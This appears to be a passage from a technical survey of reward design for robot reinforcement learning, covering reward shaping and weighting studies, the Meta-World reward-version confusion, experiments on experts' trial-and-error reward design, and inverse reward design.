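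Even after the first successes, a sparse reward gives a noisy signal. Suppose one version of a policy stacks the brick in 1% of episodes and a slightly better version in 2%. It takes about 1,200 episodes of each before the difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. If the same two versions grasp the brick in 10% and 20% of episodes, a reward for grasping reaches that threshold after about 100 episodes of each. This may help explain why intermediate rewards speed up learning even when the policy already completes the final stage occasionally.

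Many algorithms estimate the value of each action, meaning the return expected to follow it, and choose the action with the highest estimate. In *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2021) inspected these estimates for a simulated arm that had to put one red block on another. They used potential-based shaping, with a potential that rose as the arm got closer to completing the task. In one version, the network received only a camera image of the table, while in another it also received a label for the current stage, such as whether the gripper held a block.

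The table gives the highest estimated value for each type of action. The arm should pick when its gripper is empty and place when it holds a block.

| | Empty gripper: pick | Empty gripper: place | Block in hand: pick | Block in hand: place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0 | −0.147 | −0.210 | 0 |
| Shaping, image only | −0.073 | −0.090 | −0.150 | −0.112 |
| Shaping, image and stage | −0.021 | −0.152 | −0.355 | −0.061 |

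With the image alone, the network ranked the actions correctly in this example, but with an empty gripper the gap between them was only 0.017 instead of 0.147. An error that small is enough to make the arm try to place a block it doesn't have. The reward contained the right information, but the network had trouble connecting it to the few pixels that showed how many blocks were on the table. When one block was larger than the other, shaping worked well without the stage label.

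The stage label alone wasn't enough either. On a longer task, putting three coloured blocks in their bins, the network with the label but only a sparse reward never learned a good policy. With the shaping reward added, it learned one after 2,000 training steps. Shaping without the label took 10,000 steps to reach an acceptable success rate. These runs did not start entirely from scratch, because Camacho and colleagues gave the algorithm a store of 1,000 demonstration steps.

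### Terms that pull in different directions

When a reward has several terms, each one pushes the network's parameters in its own direction, called its gradient, and the update follows the sum. Suppose a network has two parameters, the task term pushes them by (3, 0), and an effort penalty pushes them by (−2, 1). The sum is (1, 1), so the policy still improves at the task, but at a third of the speed it would with the task term alone. If the designer doubles the penalty's weight, the sum becomes (−1, 2), and each update makes the policy worse at the task.

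Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2024), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, propose a method called HEPO for balancing the task reward against the hand-written terms during training. It trains two policies side by side. A reference policy learns from the hand-written terms alone. The main policy maximises

(1 + α)J + H

where J is its return from the task reward, H is its return from the hand-written terms, and α starts at zero. If the main policy does worse at the task than the reference policy, α rises and the task reward counts for more. If it does better, α falls again, but never below zero. Each policy collects half of the data, and both learn from all of it. The aim is to use the hand-written terms as help without letting the main policy fall below what those terms would achieve alone.

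The tests covered 29 simulated tasks, 24 of which involved manipulation, mostly with two robot hands. All methods in the next table built on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training robots in simulation, with five runs per task. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 1 to the average result with the benchmark's own hand-written reward. The figures are averages over the middle half of the runs.

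| What the policy was trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.17 |
| Hand-written reward alone | 0.98 |
| Sum of the two | 0.84 |
| Task reward, with the hand-written reward as a potential | 0.02 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

The first four rows differ only in the reward, and the gap between 0.17 and 0.98 is very large. For the manipulation tasks, the task reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The algorithm settings came with the benchmarks, so they may also have suited the hand-written rewards better.

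The score of 0.02 shows that potential-based shaping failed to help training here, as it did in the gridworlds. But this isn't a fair test of potentials in general, because Lee, Hong and Agrawal put the existing rewards straight into the shaping formula, including any penalties on actions, which a designer choosing a potential would normally leave out.

HEPO's advantage over the hand-written reward was modest on these tasks, where the rewards were well tuned. A HEPO run had a 62% chance of beating a run that used the hand-written reward alone. The advantage was larger with worse rewards. Twelve graduate students each had a short time to write a reward for a Franka arm opening a drawer, using the usual cycle of training, watching and editing. To prevent bias, one group worked with HEPO and the other with ordinary PPO. Lee, Hong and Agrawal then trained new policies on all 12 final rewards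 with both methods.

| Students' rewards | Score with PPO | Score with HEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Five best | 1.49 to 1.62 | 2.09 to 2.16 |
| Three in the middle | 0.30 to 0.66 | 0.96 to 2.01 |
| Four worst | 0 | 0 to 0.07 |

Rewards written by five students beat the benchmark's heavily engineered reward by about half, so extensive tuning doesn't guarantee a good reward. The three rewards in the middle of the ranking had much the same terms as the benchmark's reward but different weights. Two of the worst four had the wrong sign on the distance term, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the drawer. HEPO could make up for poor weights but not for a term that led exploration the wrong way. In this test, HEPO also had access to the task reward while PPO did not, and the comparison doesn't include the simple sum of both rewards, so some of the gain may come from adding the task reward rather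 than from adjusting its weight.

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) presents GCR-PPO, a method with a similar aim that changes the direction of conflicting gradients instead of the weights of the reward terms. It computes a separate gradient for each term and, if a penalty's gradient points against the task's, removes the opposing part. In the example above, the penalty's gradient changes from (−2, 1) to (0, 1) and the update becomes (3, 1), so the penalty no longer slows progress on the task.

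They compared it with PPO on 13 benchmark tasks, with ten runs each, and counted how many pairs of reward terms conflicted on average during training. Across the tasks, more conflict went with a larger gain in total reward. On three tasks for the Franka arm, which had between 0.2 and 2.3 conflicting pairs, the total reward changed very little: −0.8% for reaching, +1.0% for lifting a cube and +0.3% for opening a drawer. Turning a cube in a robot hand had 4.6 conflicting pairs and gained 4%, while a task in which a humanoid walks and uses its arms had 31 and gained 34%.

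Conflict between reward terms seems to have been a minor problem for ordinary arm tasks, possibly because people had already tuned the rewards for PPO. On these benchmarks, the version that protected the task's gradient gained 4.6% on average, about the same as the 4.8% gained by a version that treated all terms equally. Protecting the task's gradient mattered much more when Munn and colleagues added new objectives to humanoid running and throwing tasks. All of these scores measure total reward, including penalties, so they don't directly measure how often a robot completed its task.

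### When the weights hardly matter

Other experiments suggest that designers often don't need to choose the weights of reward terms very carefully. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The reward combined a bonus for completing the task with penalties for distance from the target and for effort. In the main task, the arm had four seconds to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display.

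Without the effort penalty, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 led to a 100% success rate. Changing the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference to success.

With a bonus of 0.25 or none, however, the arm went to the correct button but usually failed to press it. This would be expected if the bonus only has to be large enough to make finishing better than hovering, as in the waiting-arm example, but Selder and colleagues did not test that explanation. Removing either the bonus or the distance term was worse than changing its weight, and policies trained without one of them succeeded less than 25% of the time.

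Larger bonuses also slowed training. Learning levelled off after 12 million steps with a bonus of 8, 17 million with 50 and 24 million with 100. One possible reason is that common versions of PPO rescale their estimates of how good each action was to a fixed spread. If the arm succeeds half the time, the return has a standard deviation of 4 with a bonus of 8 and 50 with a bonus of 100. A difference of 1 in the distance term then shrinks from a quarter of a standard deviation to a fiftieth, so the arm gets less guidance on how to reach the button. If this is the reason, multiplying every weight by ten would change little, because only the ratios between the weights affect the policy's updates.

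Training was more sensitive to effort penalties. Selder and colleagues tried four formulas for effort, and weights of 2 or more tended to reduce success, depending on the formula. With weights above 10, three of the four formulas stopped the arm from completing the task, and in some cases from moving at all. The most robust formula penalised only the squared muscle commands. With a formula that also penalised changes in joint torque, the arm could fail the task even with ordinary bonus and distance weights.

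Which bonus weights worked also depended on whether the arm could collect the bonus repeatedly. When the finger had to follow a moving target, the arm received the bonus at every step the finger was inside the target. Weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a weight of 8, which was fine for the buttons, made tracking less accurate.

These results are compatible with the students' experience on the drawer task, where different weights on similar terms made the difference between success and mediocre performance. Selder and colleagues mostly changed one weight at a time in a reward with only three terms, and none of their tasks required grasping. The brick-stacking arm had to give up a steady reward for holding the brick before it could earn more, so the size of the holding reward determined how reliable stacking had to be before it was worth trying. Pressing a button doesn't require the robot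 to give up a reward in this way. Weights are likely to matter most for tasks with a stage where the robot must give up one reward to earn a larger one, for penalties that discourage movement the task needs, and for any reward the robot can collect repeatedly.

Some of the evidence for insensitivity is also thin. Selder and colleagues used seven runs for some settings but only three or one for others, and tested each policy on 50 button presses. But they checked their conclusions on two further tasks. With a distance term and a bonus, the simulated arm learned to type with under 10% of characters wrong and to park a toy car with a joystick in every test. With the distance term alone, it got more than 75% of characters wrong and parked the car in 40% of tests.

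The success rate also didn't reflect differences in how the arm moved. With no effort penalty, policies trained on an absolute, a squared or an exponential distance term all pressed the buttons almost every time. But with the squared and exponential terms, the arm pressed the red button with the base of its finger instead of the tip, often after several tries. A larger effort weight could remove these behaviors.

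## One benchmark run under two sets of rewards

Meta-World is a benchmark of 50 simulated manipulation tasks for a Sawyer robot arm. Its developers replaced all 50 hand-written rewards in 2021. For several years afterward, papers compared learning algorithms trained with the old rewards to algorithms trained with the new ones, though researchers usually assume that the rewards in such comparisons are the same. In *Meta-World+* (2025), McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues trained the same algorithms under both sets to find out how much difference the change made.

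The tasks include opening drawers, pressing buttons and inserting pegs. In the MT10 and MT50 settings, a single policy learns 10 or all 50 tasks together, and its input includes a label for the current task. According to Farama Foundation's *Evaluation*, part of the benchmark's documentation, researchers should score policies by success rate rather than training reward, so scores under the two sets of rewards are comparable.

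### The old rewards and the new ones

The developers adapted the old set, V1, from one reward for picking up an object and carrying it past a wall. That reward guided the gripper through a fixed sequence: move above the object and open, go down, close, rise high enough to clear any wall, move above the goal, and go down again. For other tasks, they removed the steps that didn't apply. On the pick-and-place task, V1 starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step on success, but its scale differs on other tasks. McLean and colleagues write that V1 worked reasonably well for some tasks but that optimising it would never produce a high success rate on others, which suggests those rewards were misspecified.

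V2 consists of 50 mostly separate rewards, each running from about 0 to 10 per step. The developers wanted PPO to be able to learn every task within 20 million steps. They also wanted similar scales across tasks, and no reward for movements that success doesn't require, such as rising to avoid an obstacle. Each V2 reward scores a set of conditions, for example that the object is near the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the arm has to meet two conditions at once, with scores a and b, the program combines them with a formula called the Hamacher product:

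ab ÷ (a + b − ab)

If the grasp scores 1 and nearness to the goal scores 0.2, the combined score is 0.2, which the program multiplies by ten to get a reward of 2. Once the arm has fully met one condition, the reward therefore depends only on what remains to be done. Adding the two scores would give 1.2 out of a possible 2, mostly for the grasp.

When trained on one task at a time with V2, PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. The developers could achieve this by adding conditions to a reward until PPO learned the task. Such tuning risks reward overfitting, in which a reward suits one algorithm and not others, but V2 also helped algorithms that work quite differently from PPO.

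### How papers came to mix the two

The Meta-World team announced the switch to V2 to users, stated that all 50 rewards were new, and advised people to re-run their baselines instead of relying on published curves. It explained that it made the change because, with V1, a researcher whose multi-task algorithm failed couldn't tell whether learning many tasks together was the problem or the individual tasks were too hard. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) attributes the difference between its baseline scores and those in the original Meta-World paper to the new rewards. McLean and colleagues describe the benchmark's history as one of "numerous undocumented changes", which is too strong for the switch to V2.

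But the software had no regular release schedule, and the team told users to install the latest code, so a paper that reported results on "Meta-World" could have used either set of rewards. Re-running other people's algorithms was also slow. One MT50 run took McLean and colleagues about 25 hours on an NVIDIA A100 processor, so ten runs of one algorithm would take about 250 hours. Copying a score from an earlier paper is much faster, and they think this habit probably contributed to the confusion.

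### The same algorithms under both sets

The next table covers three multi-task algorithms that papers had often compared under different rewards. Soft Modularization shares parts of a network between tasks and combines them differently for each task. PaCo gives each task some of its own parameters in addition to a shared set. MOORE combines several shared networks, called experts, and keeps what each one learns distinct from the others. All three build on soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains one network to estimate the value of each action and another to choose actions with high estimates.

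McLean and colleagues trained each algorithm with ten random seeds, tested every policy on 50 episodes per task, and averaged the middle half of the runs. The published figures come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Algorithm | Reward behind published figure | MT10 published | MT10 with V1 | MT10 with V2 | MT50 published | MT50 with V1 | MT50 with V2 |
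|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | V1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | V2 | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 | 57.3 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | V2 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

In the published results on ten tasks, MOORE came first, PaCo second and Soft Modularization last. When every method is trained with the same set of rewards, Soft Modularization comes first, MOORE second and PaCo last, whichever set is used. The 1.7-point gap between the top two under V2 is probably too small to show which is better, but Soft Modularization clearly should not have been ranked last.

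MOORE's published lead over Soft Modularization was 16.9 points. Training Soft Modularization with the V2 rewards instead of V1 raises its score by 13.5 points, which accounts for most of that lead. The rest disappears because MOORE scored 5.5 points lower in the re-run than in its own paper. If the published MOORE score is more accurate, MOORE still leads by only 3.8 points.

Some figures in *Meta-World+* are inconsistent. A second table, which compares the re-run with the original publications, gives MOORE 72.0% on MT50 with V2, not 65.3%. With that figure, MOORE would beat Soft Modularization by about six points on 50 tasks instead of tying. The same table gives PaCo's published MT10 score as 71.6%, not 85.4%, which would put PaCo level with Soft Modularization in the published ranking. Neither discrepancy changes Soft Modularization's 13.5-point gain from V2 on ten tasks.

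The reward version doesn't explain every mismatch. PCGrad, a method that removes conflicts between the gradients of different tasks, had published scores of 90% on MT10 and 70% on MT50, but McLean and colleagues got only 70.5% and 45.8% with the V1 rewards. They suspect that the original work used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

### Rewards compared with algorithms

On ten tasks, switching from the V1 rewards to the V2 rewards raised success by 13.5 points for Soft Modularization, 21.8 for MOORE and 47.4 for PaCo. When all three algorithms use V2, their success differs by at most 11.3 points. The choice of reward therefore mattered more than the choice between these algorithms.

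The reward also changed how much the algorithms appeared to differ. With V1, the best and worst are 45.2 points apart, so network design would seem to matter enormously to someone who had used only V1, but just a little to someone who had used only V2.

The effect varies more between algorithms on 50 tasks. PaCo scores 39.8 points higher with V2 than with V1, but Soft Modularization scores only 5.2 points higher and MOORE 4.1. The best and worst algorithms differ by 42.6 points with V1 and 7.4 with V2, so for Soft Modularization and MOORE the change of reward mattered less than the differences between algorithms. McLean and colleagues conclude from the learning curves of five algorithms that V1's disadvantage grows with the number of tasks, but it shrinks for the three algorithms in the table.

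PaCo's collapse under V1 may be partly due to its settings. McLean and colleagues took each algorithm's settings from its original publication, so those for PaCo and MOORE came from work with V2, and those for Soft Modularization came from work with V1. But Soft Modularization also did better with V2, despite having settings chosen for V1, so mismatched settings can't fully explain V2's advantage.

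### Why large, uneven rewards could be a problem

McLean and colleagues think V2 helps mainly because its returns are easier for the value network to predict. With a discount factor of 0.99, an arm that stays in a successful state has a value of 1,200 × 100 = 120,000 under the V1 pick-and-place reward and 10 × 100 = 1,000 under V2.

Large rewards alone would be easy to fix by dividing them all by the same number, but uneven rewards are harder to handle when one network learns several tasks. Suppose a second task gives a reward of at most 10 per step, so that its highest value is 1,000. The value network trains by reducing its squared error. A 1% error on the first task is 1,200, or 1.44 million when squared. Predicting 0 for the second task when the right answer is 1,000 gives a squared error of only 1 million. Removing a 1% error on the first task therefore reduces the squared error more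 than predicting the second task's value perfectly would.

As evidence, McLean and colleagues show that a version of SAC with a separate output for each task had a much lower training error in its value network with V2, and also succeeded more often. However, the error is lower partly because V2's rewards are smaller. Dividing every reward by 120 would divide the squared error by 14,400 even if the network's predictions were no more accurate in percentage terms. A better test would compare the error with the spread of the returns under each reward.

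### Meta-learning as a partial exception

Meta-World also has settings for meta-learning, in which an algorithm trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then must adapt to five new ones. McLean and colleagues tested two well-known methods, MAML and RL². MAML trains a network's initial weights so that a little further training can adapt them to a new task. RL² trains a network that reads the history of the current attempts, including the rewards received, and adjusts its behaviour without changing its weights.

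MAML's performance did not differ statistically significantly between the V1 and V2 rewards. RL² performed about as well as MAML with V2 but much worse with V1, where its results matched those in the original Meta-World paper.

The proposed explanation is that both methods, as implemented here, estimated the expected return with a simple linear formula, fitted from scratch to each new batch of data, rather than with a value network like SAC's. The policy updates therefore stayed a reasonable size under both rewards. But RL² also took the raw reward as an input, so under V1 its network received rewards of up to 1,200 alongside gripper coordinates of about a metre or less. Scaling down that input, without changing the reward used for training, would show whether this was the cause.

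MAML's result is some of the better evidence that the scale of the rewards matters more than their content. If the V1 rewards had guided the arm badly, MAML should have done worse with them too. But both methods had only modest success on the new tasks, and low scores make a difference hard to detect. MAML also differs from the SAC-based algorithms in many ways besides how it estimates values.

### What the comparison can't separate

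V1 and V2 differ in what they reward as well as in how much. V1 rewards a prescribed sequence of movements, which on some tasks doesn't lead to success. Its rewards also depend on a stored record of whether the gripper has already closed on the object, while the developers designed V2 to depend only on the current state. A value network without access to that record has to predict V1's rewards from incomplete information, which could raise its error at any reward scale.

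But the lowest scores can't be due only to V1 rewarding the wrong behavior. Soft Modularization reached 71.4% on ten tasks with V1, so a policy can do at least that well with those rewards. PaCo's 26.2% must reflect some difficulty PaCo has in learning from them, which could come from the scale, the sequence of steps, the hidden memory or unsuitable settings.

The re-run omits two conditions that would help to separate these causes. One would scale each V1 reward to a maximum of ten without changing its shape. The other would multiply each V2 reward to match the V1 scale for the same task. Neither change would affect the best policy for a task, so any difference in success would have to come from the learning process.

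There is only limited evidence about the effect of reward scale alone. V2's developers found during its design that rewards of up to 10 worked significantly better than rewards of up to 1, apparently because the larger scale suited PPO. PPO's usual rescaling should keep the scale from affecting the policy update much, but its value network may still be sensitive to the size of the returns. MTBench, a faster reimplementation of Meta-World, instead multiplies the dense reward by 0.01 to improve multi-task learning. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) undid that change in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. Their value networks predict probabilities for a set of value ranges instead of a single number, which makes them less sensitive to scale. The best scale seems to depend on the algorithm, so even a benchmark with consistent rewards may favour some algorithms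 over others.

### Whether papers now report the version

The current software lets users choose between V1 and V2 with the reward_func_version setting. Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions* also explains that in older papers, task names ending in "-v1" mean the original rewards and names ending in "-v2" mean the new ones.

Papers from 2026 vary in how clearly they identify their rewards. Grigsby and colleagues give the most detail. They describe the history of the rewards, explain why they restored the larger scale, and state that their reward adds a success bonus to the dense terms. They also used MTBench's Franka arm and 250-step episodes, so their scores wouldn't be directly comparable with the Sawyer results even under identical rewards. *Vintix II* (2026) lists its tasks under names such as "door-open-v2", which is enough to identify the rewards.

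Other papers don't directly state which rewards they used. The benchmark section of *METTA* (2026) covers the task sets and whether the policy can see the goal, but not the reward version. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) refers readers to an earlier paper for its setup. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) specifies the "v3 environment versions", but this doesn't identify the rewards. There is no third set of rewards, and a task named "reach-v3" can run with either V1 or V2.

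## Studies of how experts design rewards

The Meta-World developers revised their second set of rewards until PPO could learn the tasks, and most designers seem to work in a similar way. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studies language models that design rewards, mentions a joke name for the practice, "graduate student descent".

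Booth and colleagues asked whether this process leads to reward overfitting. They consider a reward overfit to a particular setup (an algorithm, its settings and an environment) if some other reward does worse in that setup but better across the wider range of setups that people might use. Overfitting makes algorithms hard to compare. If researchers remove one component from an algorithm and the algorithm learns less well, the component may be useful in general, or the reward may just suit the version they tuned it on.

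### A world with a four-number reward

Booth and colleagues used a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

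The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so a designer writes it as four numbers: one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The task metric is the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer can shape this by raising the second number above the first, which rewards the agent for drinking before it has eaten.

### How rankings changed with the settings

For the first experiment, Booth and colleagues generated rewards by taking each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1, then removed those that obviously favoured staying at the water, leaving 5,196. They trained agents ten times with each reward, using Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns. They ranked the rewards by how many steps without hunger the agents accumulated over 2,000 training episodes, then changed one setting and ranked them again.

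The next table compares the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Settings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that two randomly chosen rewards keep the same order about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], for example, agents averaged 47 steps without hunger per episode at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 6 at 0.99. One possible reason is that an endless reward of −1 has a discounted sum of −5 at 0.8 and −100 at 0.99, so a table of values that starts at zero must change much more to reach the second.

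Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so those three comparisons may reflect a changed objective as well as overfitting. Changing the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, yet its correlation is just as low. Random variation between runs also pushes the correlations towards zero, and repeating the experiment with identical settings would show by how much. Nobody would write many of the 5,196 rewards, such as those that give the most reward for being both hungry and thirsty.

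The second experiment avoided this last problem by using 107 human-written rewards, all of which encoded the task at least in easy layouts. Booth and colleagues trained agents on them with Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN). For five of the six pairs of algorithms, tau was between −0.08 and 0.13. With so few rewards, the margin of error is roughly ±0.15, so some weak correlations may have gone undetected.

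The exception was PPO and A2C, with a tau of 0.25. Some agreement makes sense because both algorithms adjust the policy directly, while the other two learn the values of actions. PPO and A2C were also the only pair with the same best reward, the sparse [0, 0, 1, 1].

The most extreme results shrank when repeated. With the reward values [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN originally averaged 46 steps without hunger per episode and A2C almost none. In thirty new runs with each algorithm, DDQN averaged about 28 and A2C about 3. The gap was still large, but selecting the most striking of 107 cases had exaggerated it.

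### Thirty experts with an hour each

Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people designing rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The participants came from four US research universities: 17 PhD students, five research master's students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, to train at least three agents while thinking aloud, and to submit the best combination. The first 12 worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid.

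Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97% shaped their reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse one. Shaping may have been reasonable, because the ten participants whose agents performed best over a whole training run received an extra $10, which gave participants a reason to want fast learning. But for PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself.

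Booth and colleagues tested whether each submitted reward encoded the task by computing its best policy directly with a planning method. A failure therefore means that the reward was misspecified, not that training fell short. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in some layouts.

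Some of the experts may never have seen food and water in opposite corners, the layout that exposed the fault. The program placed them at random for each new agent, and a third of the possible placements were in opposite corners. Someone who trained only the required three agents had a 30% chance of never seeing that layout. Robot designers face the same risk if they tune a reward on a few arrangements of objects.

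The test for overfitting covered the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues trained new agents on all of these participants' rewards, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They counted a participant's final reward as overfit if, with at least one algorithm, one of that person's earlier rewards gave 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four more per episode. By this measure, 15 of the 22 had overfit. Participant P20 had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave 28 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 0.2.

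This is weaker evidence than the test of whether rewards encoded the task. With three algorithms and about three discarded rewards per person, there were about nine chances for an earlier reward to do slightly better. The test also left out the participant's own algorithm and settings, so it can't distinguish a reward tuned to that algorithm from a poor choice of reward. Participants competed for the bonus with their own algorithm, so they had little reason to care how their reward worked with another.

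It is unclear whether professional roboticists would do better. They have more experience and more than an hour to design a reward, but their rewards have many more terms, and they usually can't compute the best policy to check their work. The graduate students' sign errors in the drawer-opening test show that designers make basic mistakes in robot tasks too. But Selder and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of weights worked for their simulated arm, and they offer guidelines to replace unstructured trial and error. They varied the weights of sensible terms, whereas many of the 5,196 gridworld rewards had the wrong signs or order, so the gridworld results probably overstate how fragile a well-structured reward is.

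Booth and colleagues recommend defining two reward functions to make comparisons between algorithms fairer. One specifies the task, and designers can tune the other like any other setting of the learning algorithm. Researchers can then adjust the second to suit each algorithm and measure success with the first.

### Why the best policy can be to drink for ever

Recordings of participants thinking aloud suggest how the misspecified rewards came about. Most (83%) set the reward values by judging how good it was to be in each state, and only 30% commented on how rewards add up over time.

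Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. P25 therefore chose the reward [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. The ranking of states looks sensible, but an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry and not thirsty, so it collects 0.3 at every step. To earn the reward of 1, it has to walk to the food, eat until it becomes thirsty again, and then walk back while receiving −1 at each step.

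On the 4 × 4 grid, the food is between 3 and 9 steps from the water. The table gives the undiscounted reward for a round trip in which the agent reaches the food before becoming thirsty. The agent then eats for ten steps on average, receiving a reward of 1 on every step but the last, when it becomes thirsty again and receives −0.35.

| Part of the trip | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
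| Walk to the food | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty | 8.65 | 8.65 |
| Walk back thirsty | −3 | −9 |
| Drink | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 6.85 | 2.65 |
| Number of steps | 17 | 29 |
| Average per step | 0.40 | 0.09 |

When the food is 9 steps away, even a successful trip earns far less per step than the 0.3 for drinking, so the best policy is to stay at the water forever. When the food is 3 steps away, the two options earn almost the same, because trips cut short by thirst lower the average from 0.40 to about 0.32. This is the same fault as in the waiting-arm example, but here the amount of harm depends on the layout.

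Changing the 0.3 to zero isn't enough, because a successful long trip would then earn 8.65 − 9 = −0.35, compared with zero for staying at the water. The penalty for being hungry and thirsty also has to shrink, because the agent incurs it all the way back from the food. With the sparse reward, drinking earns nothing and a successful trip earns 10, so leaving the water is always worthwhile.

Understanding the problem doesn't guarantee a correct reward either. Participant P23 explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to stay at the water and collect that reward instead of looking for food. Yet P23 submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which gives 0.5 for that state. By the same arithmetic, a successful long trip under this reward earns 0.48 a step, just below the 0.5 for staying at the water.

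### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers often write rewards that work only in the situations they tried, a robot could use the reward as a clue to what they want instead of following it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, worked out how to do this. Their main assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. For a given true goal, the probability that a designer writes a particular reward is proportional to

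exp(β × V)

where V is the value, measured by the true goal, of the behaviour that the reward produces in training. The number β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. If β is 1, a reward whose behaviour is worth 5 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as one whose behaviour is worth 3. Bayes' rule then turns this around, giving the probability of each possible goal once the designer has written a reward.

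Suppose an engineer tunes an arm's reward on tables that hold only a cube, and the arm later has to work next to a glass. The reward has no term for the glass. The engineer's true goal might include a penalty of 100 for knocking it over, or no penalty at all. Both goals would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward is not evidence for one over the other. If the direct path scores 8 when the glass doesn't matter and −92 when it does, and a detour scores 6 either way, a cautious planner takes the detour.

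Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a gridworld where the designer's training map had grass and dirt but no lava. On a new map with lava, a robot that optimized the reward as written drove across the lava, while one that used inverse reward design and cautious planning went around it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a related idea by training a policy for a set of plausible rewards instead of one.

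Booth and colleagues see their observations as support for inverse reward design. Eleven of their participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts but not in the hardest ones. The method can handle this kind of error if it counts only the easy layouts as tested. Five others wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts, where the method would treat bad behaviour as evidence of what the designer wanted. The formula also treats designers' mistakes as random, but many participants made the same mistake of ignoring how rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues suggest building such systematic errors into the inference.

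### Tuning an arm's reward one environment at a time

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same kind of inference to make reward design easier. A designer who tunes one reward for several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. Their method lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment. It treats these rewards as evidence about a common goal, computes how probable each possible goal is, and plans with the average weighted by those probabilities.

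In one study, 60 online workers tuned rewards for a simulated Jaco, a seven-jointed arm, in rooms with a table, a vase and a person. To make the arm follow a path shown on the screen, they moved four sliders that set how much weight the reward gave to the arm's distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Each worker tried two methods, tuning one reward for all rooms together and tuning a separate reward for each room.

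Separate tuning took significantly less time and led to significantly lower regret, which here means the reward lost by not taking the best path. Averaged over this study and a similar one in a gridworld, time fell by 51.4% and regret in new environments by 69.8%. Part of the benefit could have come from the inference rather than the separate tuning, but separate tuning still led to lower regret when Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the jointly tuned rewards.

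The advantage of separate tuning depended on how well the problem divided into parts. In further gridworld tests with five types of terrain, it helped most when each environment contained three or four types. With two, joint tuning was already easy, and with all five, each environment was as complicated as the whole problem. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

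These participants had an easier job than most reward designers. They saw the correct path and started with the right four terms, so they only had to find the weights. The arm also used a motion planner, which computes a path directly from the reward, so the study avoided the difficulties of training a policy. The result is good evidence that separate tuning helps people choose tradeoffs, but not that it helps them choose terms or write a reward that an algorithm can learn from.

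### Studies from 2025 and 2026

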